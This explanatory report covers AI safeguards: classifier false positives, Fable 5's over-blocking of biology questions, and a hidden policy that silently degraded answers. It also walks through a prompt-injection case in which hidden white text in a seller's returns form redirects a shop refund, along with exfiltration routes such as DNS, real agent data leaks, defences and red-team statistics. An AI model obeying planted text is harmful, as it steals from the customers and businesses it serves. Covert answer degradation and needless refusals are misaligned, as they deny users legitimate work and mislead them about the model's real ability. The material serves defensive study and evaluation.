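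The high-risk category is the hardest for a classifier to screen. Penetration testers do much of what criminals do, but they differ in who they are and whether the system's owner has agreed. A conversation may contain no reliable evidence of either, and a criminal can claim to have permission. Any threshold that lets a tester through will therefore also let through a criminal who sends the same words. To address this, Anthropic checks the person separately, through programmes that give vetted security professionals and life scientists access to models with looser safeguards.

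The line between the low-risk and high-risk categories can move as other models improve. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but it sees little reason to block a search that anyone could run elsewhere. The same request could therefore be high-risk now and low-risk a few months later, even if the classifier and the user have not changed.

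Besides raising the threshold, a developer can reduce false positives by training a classifier that better separates harmful from harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an example. At launch, Fable 5 sent almost all biology questions to a weaker fallback model. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now mostly get through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the fallback. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the post does not report how many such requests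 it misses.

### Why most flags can be false

Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose a system checks 10 million exchanges, 10 of which are real attacks, and flags 5,000 of them (0.05%), including all 10 attacks. The other 4,990 flags are false positives, so only 0.2% of its flags are correct, even though it wrongly flagged only about one in 2,000 harmless exchanges.

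The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = (share of attacks caught × share of exchanges that are attacks) ÷ share of exchanges flagged

In the example this is 1 × 0.000001 ÷ 0.0005, or 0.002. If 1,000 of the exchanges had been attacks and the system had caught them all within the same 5,000 flags, 20% of the flags would have been correct. A developer doesn't know the true number of attacks, because the system doesn't flag the ones that get through. The flag rate alone doesn't measure how well a system works. A program that flagged 5,000 exchanges at random would have the same flag rate and would probably catch none of the ten attacks.

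This helps explain why developers use cascades and impose mild consequences on flagged users. If the probe in the example escalated 5.5% of the exchanges, the larger classifier would have to examine 550,000 and clear all but 5,000. A person who spent two minutes on each remaining flag would need about 167 hours to review them all and would find ten attacks. Banning everyone flagged would punish about 500 innocent people for every attacker, assuming each person was flagged once. Sending flagged users to a weaker model instead would do much less damage.

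Repeated flags on one account are stronger evidence than a single flag, but weaker than the average false positive rate suggests, because false positives are not spread evenly. A toxicologist may trigger them often, while someone who asks for recipes may never trigger one. In the example, if all 5,000 flags fell on the 1% of exchanges that dealt with chemistry and biology, 5% of those exchanges would be flagged. An account with twenty flags could belong to a persistent attacker or to a toxicologist, and a reviewer would have to read the conversations to find out which.

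Flag rates also depend on the unit being counted. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, while the older system's figure was 0.05% of traffic. Much of that hundredfold gap could come from counting sessions instead of exchanges. If every exchange had an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, a session of 100 exchanges would have a 4.9% chance of at least one. Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects, so their rate per exchange is probably higher than the older system's, but the two published percentages don't show how much higher.

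### Complaints about blocked work

Fable 5's users noticed the large safety margin at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* said its filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

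Critics also objected to interventions that users couldn't see. Fable 5 launched with another classifier, for requests about building frontier language models, and Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. When it triggered, the system reduced the quality of the answer without telling the user. Understanding AI quotes one critic, Lambert, who called a model that does this "categorically misaligned". Anthropic changed the policy within days of the launch, and it now openly sends these requests to an Opus model. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), while warning that users might see more false positives as the company refined the classifiers.

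One argument for hiding an intervention is that revealing whether each attempt was blocked can help automated attacks improve. But if the intervention is hidden, a researcher testing the model could mistake the degraded answers for its real ability, and a customer would not know to report a false positive. An auditor would have to rely entirely on the developer's records to discover the intervention.

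Anthropic defends the visible blocks on the grounds that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that refining the biology classifier first would have delayed general access to the model by weeks or months, including for the many people who never ask about biology. This seems a reasonable argument for a temporary measure, and the company loosened the biology filter two months later. In the meantime, the blocks mostly hindered people whose work resembled the misuse. After launch, Anthropic also added a classifier that flagged programmers' harmless requests more often during routine coding.

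The September release of Fable 5.1 loosened the cybersecurity filter too. Anthropic expects users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of that drop comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, though it still isn't allowed to write exploits for them. So the figure doesn't show how much better the classifier has become at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the company kept a wider safety margin because the model is more capable, and that its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

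Published false-positive figures also depend on what the developer counts as a false positive. *Made with Fable 5.1* defines it as a flag on benign content, while the system card defines it as a flag on a use that the classifier is not intended to block. These definitions give different results for a penetration tester with a signed contract. The work is legitimate, but Fable 5.1's safeguards are meant to redirect it to an Opus model, so a flag on it is a false positive under the first definition but not under the second.

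## How prompt injection reaches agents and how agents are protected

A classifier that detects weapons or malware content will not flag a stolen refund at the online shop, because refunds are an ordinary part of the assistant's work. Attackers often use prompt injection to get ordinary actions like this carried out for the wrong person. To catch these attacks, a guardrail has to establish where an instruction came from and whether anyone with authority wanted the action.

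### An injection in the shop

Suppose a customer buys a £180 vase from a seller on the shop's marketplace and it arrives broken. The customer emails the shop and attaches the seller's returns form. The seller has hidden a notice to the shop's assistant in the form, using white text on a white background. The notice gives the seller's own account as the place to send refunds.

1. The shop's classifier checks the customer's email, which is honest, and passes it.
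2. The assistant calls a tool to read the attachment. The tool extracts all the text in the file, whatever its colour, and the software adds it to the model's context.
3. The model now has the shop's instructions, the customer's complaint and the seller's paragraph in one stream of text. If it treats the paragraph as an instruction, it asks the refund tool to send £180 to the seller's account.
4. The rule check finds that £180 is below the £200 limit and lets the payment through.
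5. The model tells the customer that the refund is on its way. The classifier that reads its replies finds nothing wrong.

The filter on the customer's message could not have caught the attack, because it ran before the software opened the attachment. The shop could also filter attachments, but it would need a classifier trained to recognise misplaced instructions.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the success of such an attack depends partly on whether the software cleans the text before the model reads it. Removing invisible text would stop this version, but the seller could put the same paragraph in the small print, which few customers read.

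Planted text can also tamper with the agent's existing task instead of replacing its instructions, and *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests attacks of this kind. In the shop, the form might falsely state that the seller has already reimbursed the customer and that the shop now owes the seller. A model that has learned to ignore commands in documents might still believe this, because it has to believe some of what it reads to handle returns. The paper found that existing defences don't address some forms of influence.

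### Where planted text comes from

An attacker can use anything that the agent reads and that someone outside the business can influence.

| Channel | Who can plant text there | Why it is useful to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Site owners, and anyone who can post a comment or review | The agent may visit a page that the user never chose |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | It arrives without anyone asking for it |
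| Documents, support tickets and logs | Customers, suppliers, job applicants | Staff may treat them as internal once they are on file |
| Screenshots | Anyone who controls part of what is on the screen | Filters that read only text miss words in a picture |
| Tool outputs | Anyone who can change the data behind the tool | The software fetches them automatically |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier | The model may read them before it starts any task |
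| Memory | Anyone whose text the agent has previously saved | The text can take effect long after the original has gone |
| Other agents | Anyone who has already misled one of them | The message seems to come from a colleague |

*CoDeL* (2026) lists published attacks through tools, live web pages, retrieved documents and screenshots. In one, a single poisoned document took over a multi-step workflow. *NetInjectBench* (2026) covers agents that help run computer networks, which read logs and runbooks (written procedures for engineers). Logs can contain an outsider's text even though a program writes them, because the program often copies in what people type, such as the username in a failed login.

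An agent learns what a tool does from a short description written by the tool's supplier. This text is easy to overlook, and a dishonest supplier can add instructions to it that affect even tasks in which the agent never uses the tool. An agent's memory can also carry an attack into later conversations. If the shop's assistant saved a note from the vase seller's form about where refunds go, it might send later refunds to the same account. An investigator who looked only at those later conversations would find no suspicious attachment.

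One piece of planted text can also reach many agents. *AgentCanary* (2026) argues that this matters more than the chance of success on any one occasion, because an attacker can poison a shared page once and need do nothing more as agent after agent reads it. Anthropic gives the example of an email sent to a thousand inboxes. If each agent that summarised it had an independent 0.1% chance of obeying, the attacker would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. But copies of the same model tend to obey the same text, so the attacker would more often get either no victims or many at once.

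The attacker's main disadvantage is that, as *Beyond Instruction Override* points out, someone who plants text cannot control whether or when an agent reads it. The vase seller, for example, has to wait for a customer to complain.

The harm depends on what the agent can do. A benchmark by the security company Gray Swan focuses on irreversible harms: leaking private data, destroying data, compromising a computer system and making unintended payments. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing injection tools to target AI agents.

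### Private data and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can then plant text that instructs the agent to find private data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack, because the agent then has no private data to steal, never reads the attacker's text or can't send the data out.

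The shop's assistant has all three, since it looks up orders, reads strangers' emails and sends replies. Most useful office agents do too, and people want them largely because they can connect a private calendar or filing system with outside messages.

The routes through which an agent can leak data are often hard to recognise. An agent that can't send email may still be able to open a web page, and the address it requests can contain stolen data. Just looking up a website's name can leak data. The domain name system (DNS), which converts names into network addresses, passes each query to a server run by the name's owner, so an attacker who owns the name can read any data the agent put in it.

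Willison's rule is about data theft, but an agent can do serious damage without meeting all three conditions. The vase seller only needs the assistant to read the form and use the refund tool, so the shop could lose £180 even if the assistant had no access to customer records. An operator therefore also has to consider which actions the agent can take after reading untrusted content.

### Leaks from Salesforce and Atlassian

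*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, September 2026) reported a set of weaknesses called SalesBleed in Agentforce, the agents that Salesforce sells to businesses. The weaknesses exposed customer and sales data from companies' customer-relationship systems. The attack used prompt injection to reach the data and DNS to send it out. It was "zero-click", meaning it didn't need a victim to open a link or approve anything.

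PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes another zero-click attack, on an agent that works across the products of the software company Atlassian. In the researchers' demonstration, the attack sent Jira tickets (records of a team's tasks and bugs) and Confluence documents (internal pages) to the attacker's logs. It bypassed a setting that let customers control web searches for their whole organisation. An administrator who had used the setting could reasonably have thought that it prevented this kind of leak.

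*AI agent security* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that four research teams had compromised agents in four different ways within ten days. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, which operates a web browser, and an agent's stored memory.

Vendors often repair such leaks by blocking the specific route the data took, for example by restricting which addresses the agent's software can contact. This works even if the next attacker finds better wording. But the model still tends to follow planted text, so an attacker who finds another route can use the same kind of injection again. None of these demonstrations establishes that criminals had used the flaws against real customers.

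### How each protection works

Developers train models to resist prompt injection by giving them tasks that contain planted instructions and rewarding them for finishing the task without following those instructions. This training protects every product that uses the model and adds almost nothing to the cost of running it. But it can also make the model overcautious. People often want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as the steps for assembling a report, and an overcautious model will ignore them or keep asking for confirmation.

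**Scanning what the agent retrieves.** Anthropic runs probes on tool results in many of its products and flags text that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. In the shop, this check would come between steps 2 and 3. It mostly interferes with tasks that involve legitimate text that looks suspicious. For example, an agent sorting a security team's email has to read many messages about prompt injection, some of which quote real attacks. A scanner will also have difficulty detecting false information that contains no instruction.

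**Checking each action.** A second check can examine the model's proposed tool call before it runs. The shop's £200 limit is a simple policy check. A more ambitious check tries to establish whether the user's request justifies the action. Anthropic's "auto mode", the default permission setting in Claude Code, combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. An attack has to get past the probes when it enters and the classifier when the model tries to act on it.

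MELON, a research defence that *CoDeL* describes, checks whether an action comes from the user's request by running the task a second time with the request hidden from the model. In the shop, the model would receive the seller's form but not the customer's complaint. If it still tried to pay the seller, the form was probably causing the payment, and the software could block it. Running the task twice uses much more computing time. The software would probably also block the action if a customer wrote "please do what the attached form asks", because the form would produce the same action in both runs. It might also miss the false statement about reimbursement, which would prompt a payment only if the model knew that someone had asked for one.

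**Tracking untrusted data.** The software labels each piece of data with its source, and the label stays with the data as it moves. The shop could require every refund destination to come from its own order records. An account number from the seller's form would have the wrong label, so the refund tool would reject it even if the form had fooled the model. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists CaMeL and Fides among the systems that track data this way.

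This is difficult because a language model mixes its sources. Once it has read the form, the form may have influenced anything it writes, including a decision to refund the right card for the wrong reason. Wang and colleagues point out that something an agent has read can influence its decision without justifying it. A strict system would have to label all the model's later output as untrusted and would soon block much of the assistant's work, while a looser one would miss some of the influence.

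One defence separates planning from reading. Suppose a shop's assistant handles refunds, and someone has planted instructions in a refund form. One model receives only trusted instructions and writes the plan: find the order, check for damage, refund the original card. A second model reads the form, but it has no tools and can only fill in a blank such as "damaged: yes or no". The planted instructions never reach the planner and can at most produce a false answer. This gives much stronger protection than asking one model to be careful, but it rules out tasks whose next step depends on what a document says, such as "read the courier's letter and deal with whatever it asks for".

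**Limiting powers and asking a person.** Under least privilege, an agent gets only the access it needs for the task. The shop could let its assistant see only the orders of the customer who wrote in, and send refunds only to the original card. Customers who had closed that card's account or were returning a gift would then have to wait for a member of staff.

The shop could also have someone approve every refund. If it made 300 refunds a day and one in 1,000 was fraudulent, the approver would see a fraudulent one about every three days. Most people would start clicking "approve" out of habit, especially if the screen showed the amount but not the destination. Approval is more useful when the software requires it only in rare cases, such as when a destination comes from an untrusted document.

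It is harder to measure how many ordinary tasks a defence disrupts than how many attacks it stops. Anthropic's latest detailed injection test results show how many attacks succeed with and without safeguards, but not how many ordinary tasks the safeguards interrupt. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) found that some tests record a defence as rejecting legitimate work when the task failed because the test software broke or the model wasn't capable of it. A shop can avoid this mistake by running the same past emails through the assistant with the protection on and off, and having someone read every case in which the result changed.

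### Measured rates in late 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. One set uses the Gray Swan benchmark, whose attacks come from public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these competitions. The group behind the paper includes members from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the US and UK government testing institutes. The version of the benchmark in the card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models. The figures below are the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

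| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection-specific safeguards, while the other models may have had theirs on, so the comparison probably doesn't favor the Claude models. For Fable 5.1, nearly all the risk was in computer use, where the model works from what is on the screen. Its rate there after 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% for other tools.

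These attacks were fixed in advance. Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that had trained on the test scenarios and was allowed 200 attempts at each. For browser use, Anthropic made up to 10 attempts per scenario with attacks first developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The next table gives the share of individual attempts that succeeded without and with injection safeguards. All three models had extended reasoning switched on.

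| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, stronger version of Shade (200 attempts) | 56.87% → 12.80% | 90.93% → 18.21% | 19.47% → 15.76% |
| Computer use, Shade (200 attempts) | 0.07% → 0.07% | 0.18% → 0.18% | 2.25% → 1.46% |
| Browser use (10 attempts) | 2.64% → 0% | 2.09% → 0% | 0.28% → 0% |

In the coding test, the probes stopped most of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Fable 5.1. But Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, down from 38 without the probes, because an attacker with 200 attempts needs only one to work.

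Anthropic regards the coding test as a stress test rather than a prediction of how real attacks would go, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. This argument is reasonable for a company's private agent but weaker for a widely sold product such as Claude Code, since an attacker can buy a copy and practice on it before planting an injection.

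The browser results are the most encouraging, because auto mode stopped every attack on these three models. But even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers would try, finding no successful attacks would be consistent with up to about 2.7% of scenarios being vulnerable. Attackers who adapted to auto mode might also do better than these attacks from an older model.

The system card also describes a case in which a guardrail against one kind of misuse may have made a different attack easier. In the stronger coding test, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier sent about 64% of requests to a fallback model, the older Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful injection went through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. However, the classifier chose which requests went to Opus 4.8, so the two models may have faced different attacks, and the fallback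 made no noticeable difference on the Gray Swan benchmark. Operators should still test their guardrails together, because testing each one alone would have missed this possible interaction.

Newer models seem at least as resistant. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in its system card. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls it more resistant overall. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported an improvement in the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5.

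### Reading the trend

Attack success rates have also fallen over the longer term, with some reversals. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported rates for that model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100 on an earlier Gray Swan test. Fable 5.1's rate after ten attempts was 0.7%. Much of that difference is probably real improvement, although the two tests used different attacks.

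Changing the test can affect a measured attack success rate as much as changing the model. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that Opus 5's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark was 2.0% after 15 attempts. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. The new attacks are the most likely explanation for the increase.

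VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, while an attacker in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. By September, the stronger Shade attacker succeeded against the newer Opus 5 in every coding scenario, so the earlier coding result may have depended as much on the attacker as on the model.

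Some newer models have also been less resistant to prompt injection than their predecessors. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent settings, though its safeguards closed the gap. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. The analysis criticises Anthropic for disclosing this quietly under a reassuring headline, and reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows comparable declines.

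Tests can exaggerate the danger too. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* re-examined a model with a reported attack success rate of 62.8% and measured 0%. The model had reached the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and declined to follow it every time. With 41 refusals, the true rate for those attacks could still be several percent, but not close to 62.8%. Before relying on a rate, a reader needs to know whether the agent encountered the attack and what the researchers counted as success.

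### Can a better model solve it?

Observers disagree about how far this progress can go. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a comment published on Willison's site (2026). He considered this more exciting than any of the model's other scores. The Decoder went further and suggested in its headline that Opus 5 might have solved injection in browsers, because no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios.

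In the September figures, Opus 5 followed planted instructions in 7 of 110 browser scenarios without safeguards, and in none when the probes and the check on tool calls were added. Cherny did not claim that the problem was solved, and these figures don't support that conclusion for the model alone.

Willison doubts that anyone should rely on protection inside the model. In the 2025 post, he argued that an attacker can phrase a malicious instruction in an unlimited number of ways, so a developer can't be confident that a model will resist every time. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly wants operators to limit what a misled model can do, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends the same. OpenAI, which would benefit commercially from a solution, acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

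Much of the disagreement is about what failure rate is acceptable. Businesses already accept that their staff sometimes fall for forged letters, so a model that made fewer such mistakes could be a good replacement even if it was never perfect. But a 1% failure rate is probably worse in a model than among a company's staff, because text that fools one copy of a model may fool thousands, while a forged letter that fools one clerk may not fool the next. The attacker can also keep searching for the rare wording that works.

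Containment also has limits. A shop that blocks every action influenced by a document can't process returns forms. If it allows some influence, it has to decide which, so a person or system must still judge whether a document is believable. Better models would help with that judgment.

The current evidence favours containment for any action where even one mistake would be unacceptable. Shade's results in coding are too high for an operator to rely on the model's judgement, even with probes running, when an agent has valuable secrets and an open internet connection. For minor, reversible actions, the best current models may already be reliable enough. A shop could reasonably let its assistant reschedule deliveries after reading a stranger's email, but allow refunds only to the original card.

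## How red teams test guardrails and what their results show

A shop that lets its assistant reschedule deliveries but not redirect refunds is relying on an estimate of how often attackers would succeed at each. It can get that estimate from a red-team campaign, but the result depends heavily on who attacked, what they knew, how long they kept trying and what counted as success. So two competent campaigns against the same guardrail can produce very different failure rates.

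### Planning a campaign

A campaign begins with a threat model, which describes the attacker's aims, knowledge and powers. The shop might worry about a marketplace seller who can plant text in a returns form but never sees the assistant's replies. It might also worry about a customer who can send any number of emails and read every answer. The shop should test the two cases separately because only the customer can learn from each failure, and an average of the two success rates would not describe either attacker.

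The shop then decides how much access to give its testers. They often get more than a real attacker would, such as a description of the guardrails or the classifier's exact score for each attempt. Scores speed up the search because a tester can see that one wording lowered the score slightly and build on it. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence in the system. Attackers may eventually learn those details, and a guardrail that works only while its design is secret could then fail all at once.

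The testers also need target tasks and a definition of success. A refund attack succeeds if the money goes to an account that isn't the customer's, but success is harder to define for jailbreaks. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can disagree about whether text is harmful, and that some inputs produce harmful text without revealing any weakness. For example, a user who pastes in a dangerous passage and asks the model to repeat it learns nothing new.

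Red-team results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In Anthropic's first bounty programme for Constitutional Classifiers, testers tried to get answers to ten questions about weapons. Sharma and colleagues received four reports with a good enough answer to the hardest question and more than 30 with a good enough answer to the easiest. The same classifiers would have looked much weaker if all ten questions had resembled the easiest one. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

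Finally, the campaign needs a budget of attempts, hours or computing power. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked at all, not how much effort it took to break. An operator may want to know both. A guardrail that takes an expert 100 hours to break will stop most people, but not a criminal who gets the finished jailbreak from that expert.

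### Grading the answers

Nobody can safely test a weapons answer by following it, so Sharma and colleagues compared the answers testers obtained with those of a model that Anthropic had not trained to refuse. They used the unguarded model's answers to generate a rubric, a checklist of the details that a useful answer would contain. Another model scored each tester's answer against the rubric, and the answer passed if it scored at least half of the unguarded model's average.

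Some testers learned to exploit the grading rubric. In the highest-scoring reports, they mostly reworded the question until it was nearly harmless, or drew out answers so long that parts happened to match the rubric. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading was weaker than the classifiers. The number of passing answers probably overstates how much dangerous help testers received.

Automatic grading can also hide successful attacks. Rando and colleagues warn that an attack that fools the guardrail may fool the judging model too, so the campaign records a success as a failure. In the extreme case, if a developer used the same model as both filter and judge, the filter would get a perfect score however many harmful answers it missed. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand, which is slow but worth doing whenever a conclusion depends on a few successes.

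### Who does the attacking

A company's own staff can test every version before release, and they know which parts of the design are awkward. Nasr and colleagues encourage researchers to try to break their own defences for this reason. But staff may share the assumptions of the people who built the guardrail, and their employer has an interest in a low failure rate.

In a bounty programme, outsiders attack the system and the company pays them for results. For Anthropic's first programme, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active. The company offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out $95,000 in all. Bounties attract people with varied skills, but they look for whatever earns money. In this programme, an answer with half the expected detail was enough for payment, so testers had little reason to look for more complete ones. Sharma and colleagues used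 usage logs and testers' own reports to estimate that testers spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The often-quoted figure of 3,000 hours comes from the bottom of that range.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak in that programme's 3,000 hours of testing, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a real product. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to attack for a week. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 researchers logged more than 300,000 chats, and four teams earned $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks. The earlier result did not predict this one, though the difference may not be due to the testers alone, because the demonstration may have had less strict settings than the prototype.

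Government testers can bring knowledge of national security that few bounty hunters have, and companies may trust them with more access. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described their work with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received early versions of the classifiers, internal design documents and live classifier scores. They also received models with different levels of protection, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each added safeguard.

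OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a CAISI team found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The team at first thought that nobody could exploit these ordinary software flaws, but it then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Separate tests of the model and the software around it would probably have missed this attack.

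AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI turned off account bans for the testers and let them read the reasoning of its internal monitoring models. This access and the lack of bans made flaws easier to find, but AISI's successes don't show whether a real attacker could finish the work before being banned. By the end of the most intensive period, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system and triggered many flags while developing them.

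Both accounts come from companies that want to show the cooperation is working, and neither includes a failure rate that outsiders could compare with another system's. AISI has jailbroken every model it tested, but in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models over six months. Davies calls time a rough measure. More capable models were not much more resistant, so upgrading the model may not make jailbreaks harder.

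Automated attackers cost less than human testers to run repeatedly and aren't limited by boredom. In a 2025 comparison on a selected set of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a human competition collectively succeeded every time. Automated attackers have since improved, as Boundary Point Jailbreaking and the Shade results show. People still seem useful for finding new kinds of attack, and programs seem useful for refining those attacks over thousands of attempts.

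### The Constitutional Classifiers++ campaigns

Cunningham and colleagues ran a bounty campaign against each of their four designs, from the older pair of classifiers to the final system with a probe. In each campaign, they asked testers for one technique that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As before, an answer passed if it earned at least half of an unguarded model's rubric score. The researchers classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got passing answers to at least six of the questions. The maximum payment was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

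The last column of the table is a 95% interval calculated from the published counts, as explained below.

| Design | Queries | High-risk findings | Findings per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

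Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest design got passing answers to all eight questions, and testers said these took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the two attacks on the exchange classifier did the same, after 100 hours. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no attack that got passing answers to all eight. The single high-risk attack took 30 hours to find.

The cascade's bounty campaign also produced no universal jailbreak, but according to a footnote in the paper, expert red teamers working outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues do not report a similar expert success against the final system, but the cascade's history is a good reason not to treat the final campaign's result as proof that no universal jailbreak exists.

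The number of findings per million queries measures how often testers discovered a serious attack, including the queries they spent on ideas that failed, so it doesn't show how often a known attack works. Someone who learns a working jailbreak from its discoverer can skip the search and may succeed immediately, until the developer fixes the weakness.

### What 13 and 2 findings can establish

The exchange classifier had less than half the older pair's rate of high-risk findings, but the counts are small enough that much of the difference could be due to chance.

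Suppose a system's true rate would produce an average of ten findings per campaign. One campaign might still produce seven and the next thirteen. If findings occur independently and at a steady rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each count n:

P(n) = λⁿ e^(−λ) / n!

The 95% interval for the older pair's average count, λ, runs from 6.9 to 22.2. If λ were 6.9, there would be 13 or more findings only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 22.2, there would be 13 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both ends by 695,000 queries gives 10 to 32 findings per million. The same calculation for the exchange classifier's two findings gives 1.1 to 32 per million. The older pair's interval lies almost entirely within the exchange classifier's, so the exchange classifier could be many times better than the older pair, about the same or somewhat worse.

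Two rates can differ clearly even when their intervals overlap, so comparing the counts directly is useful. The two campaigns together produced 15 findings, and the exchange classifier received about 25% of the queries. If both systems were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would account for two or fewer of the 15 findings about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true difference of this size, Anthropic would have needed roughly two million queries against each system.

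The evidence for an improvement is stronger when the three newer designs are pooled. Between them, they had 8 findings in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the older pair, a result at least this favourable would occur about 4% or 5% of the time. There are also plausible reasons to expect a classifier to do better when it can read the question and answer together, so a real improvement is likely. But the evidence doesn't establish how large it is or which of the newer designs is the most robust.

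The calculations also assume that findings are independent. But one talented tester may account for several of them, or a tester who finds a weakness may submit variations on it. Either would make the intervals too narrow.

The conditions changed between campaigns too. The older pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two designs guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final system was built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions and rubrics for practice, and shifted more of the reward to universal jailbreaks. Some of these changes probably helped testers, but the new questions could have been easier or harder. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from people the classifier refused more than 5% of the time. This excluded people who had joined for other reasons, but it might also have excluded skilled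 testers who rarely triggered the classifier.

### What zero findings can establish

A guardrail's failure rate can be above zero even when a campaign finds no failures. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The 95% upper limit on the rate after zero successes is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule gives the 2.7% limit mentioned earlier for the 110 browser scenarios in which no injection succeeded.

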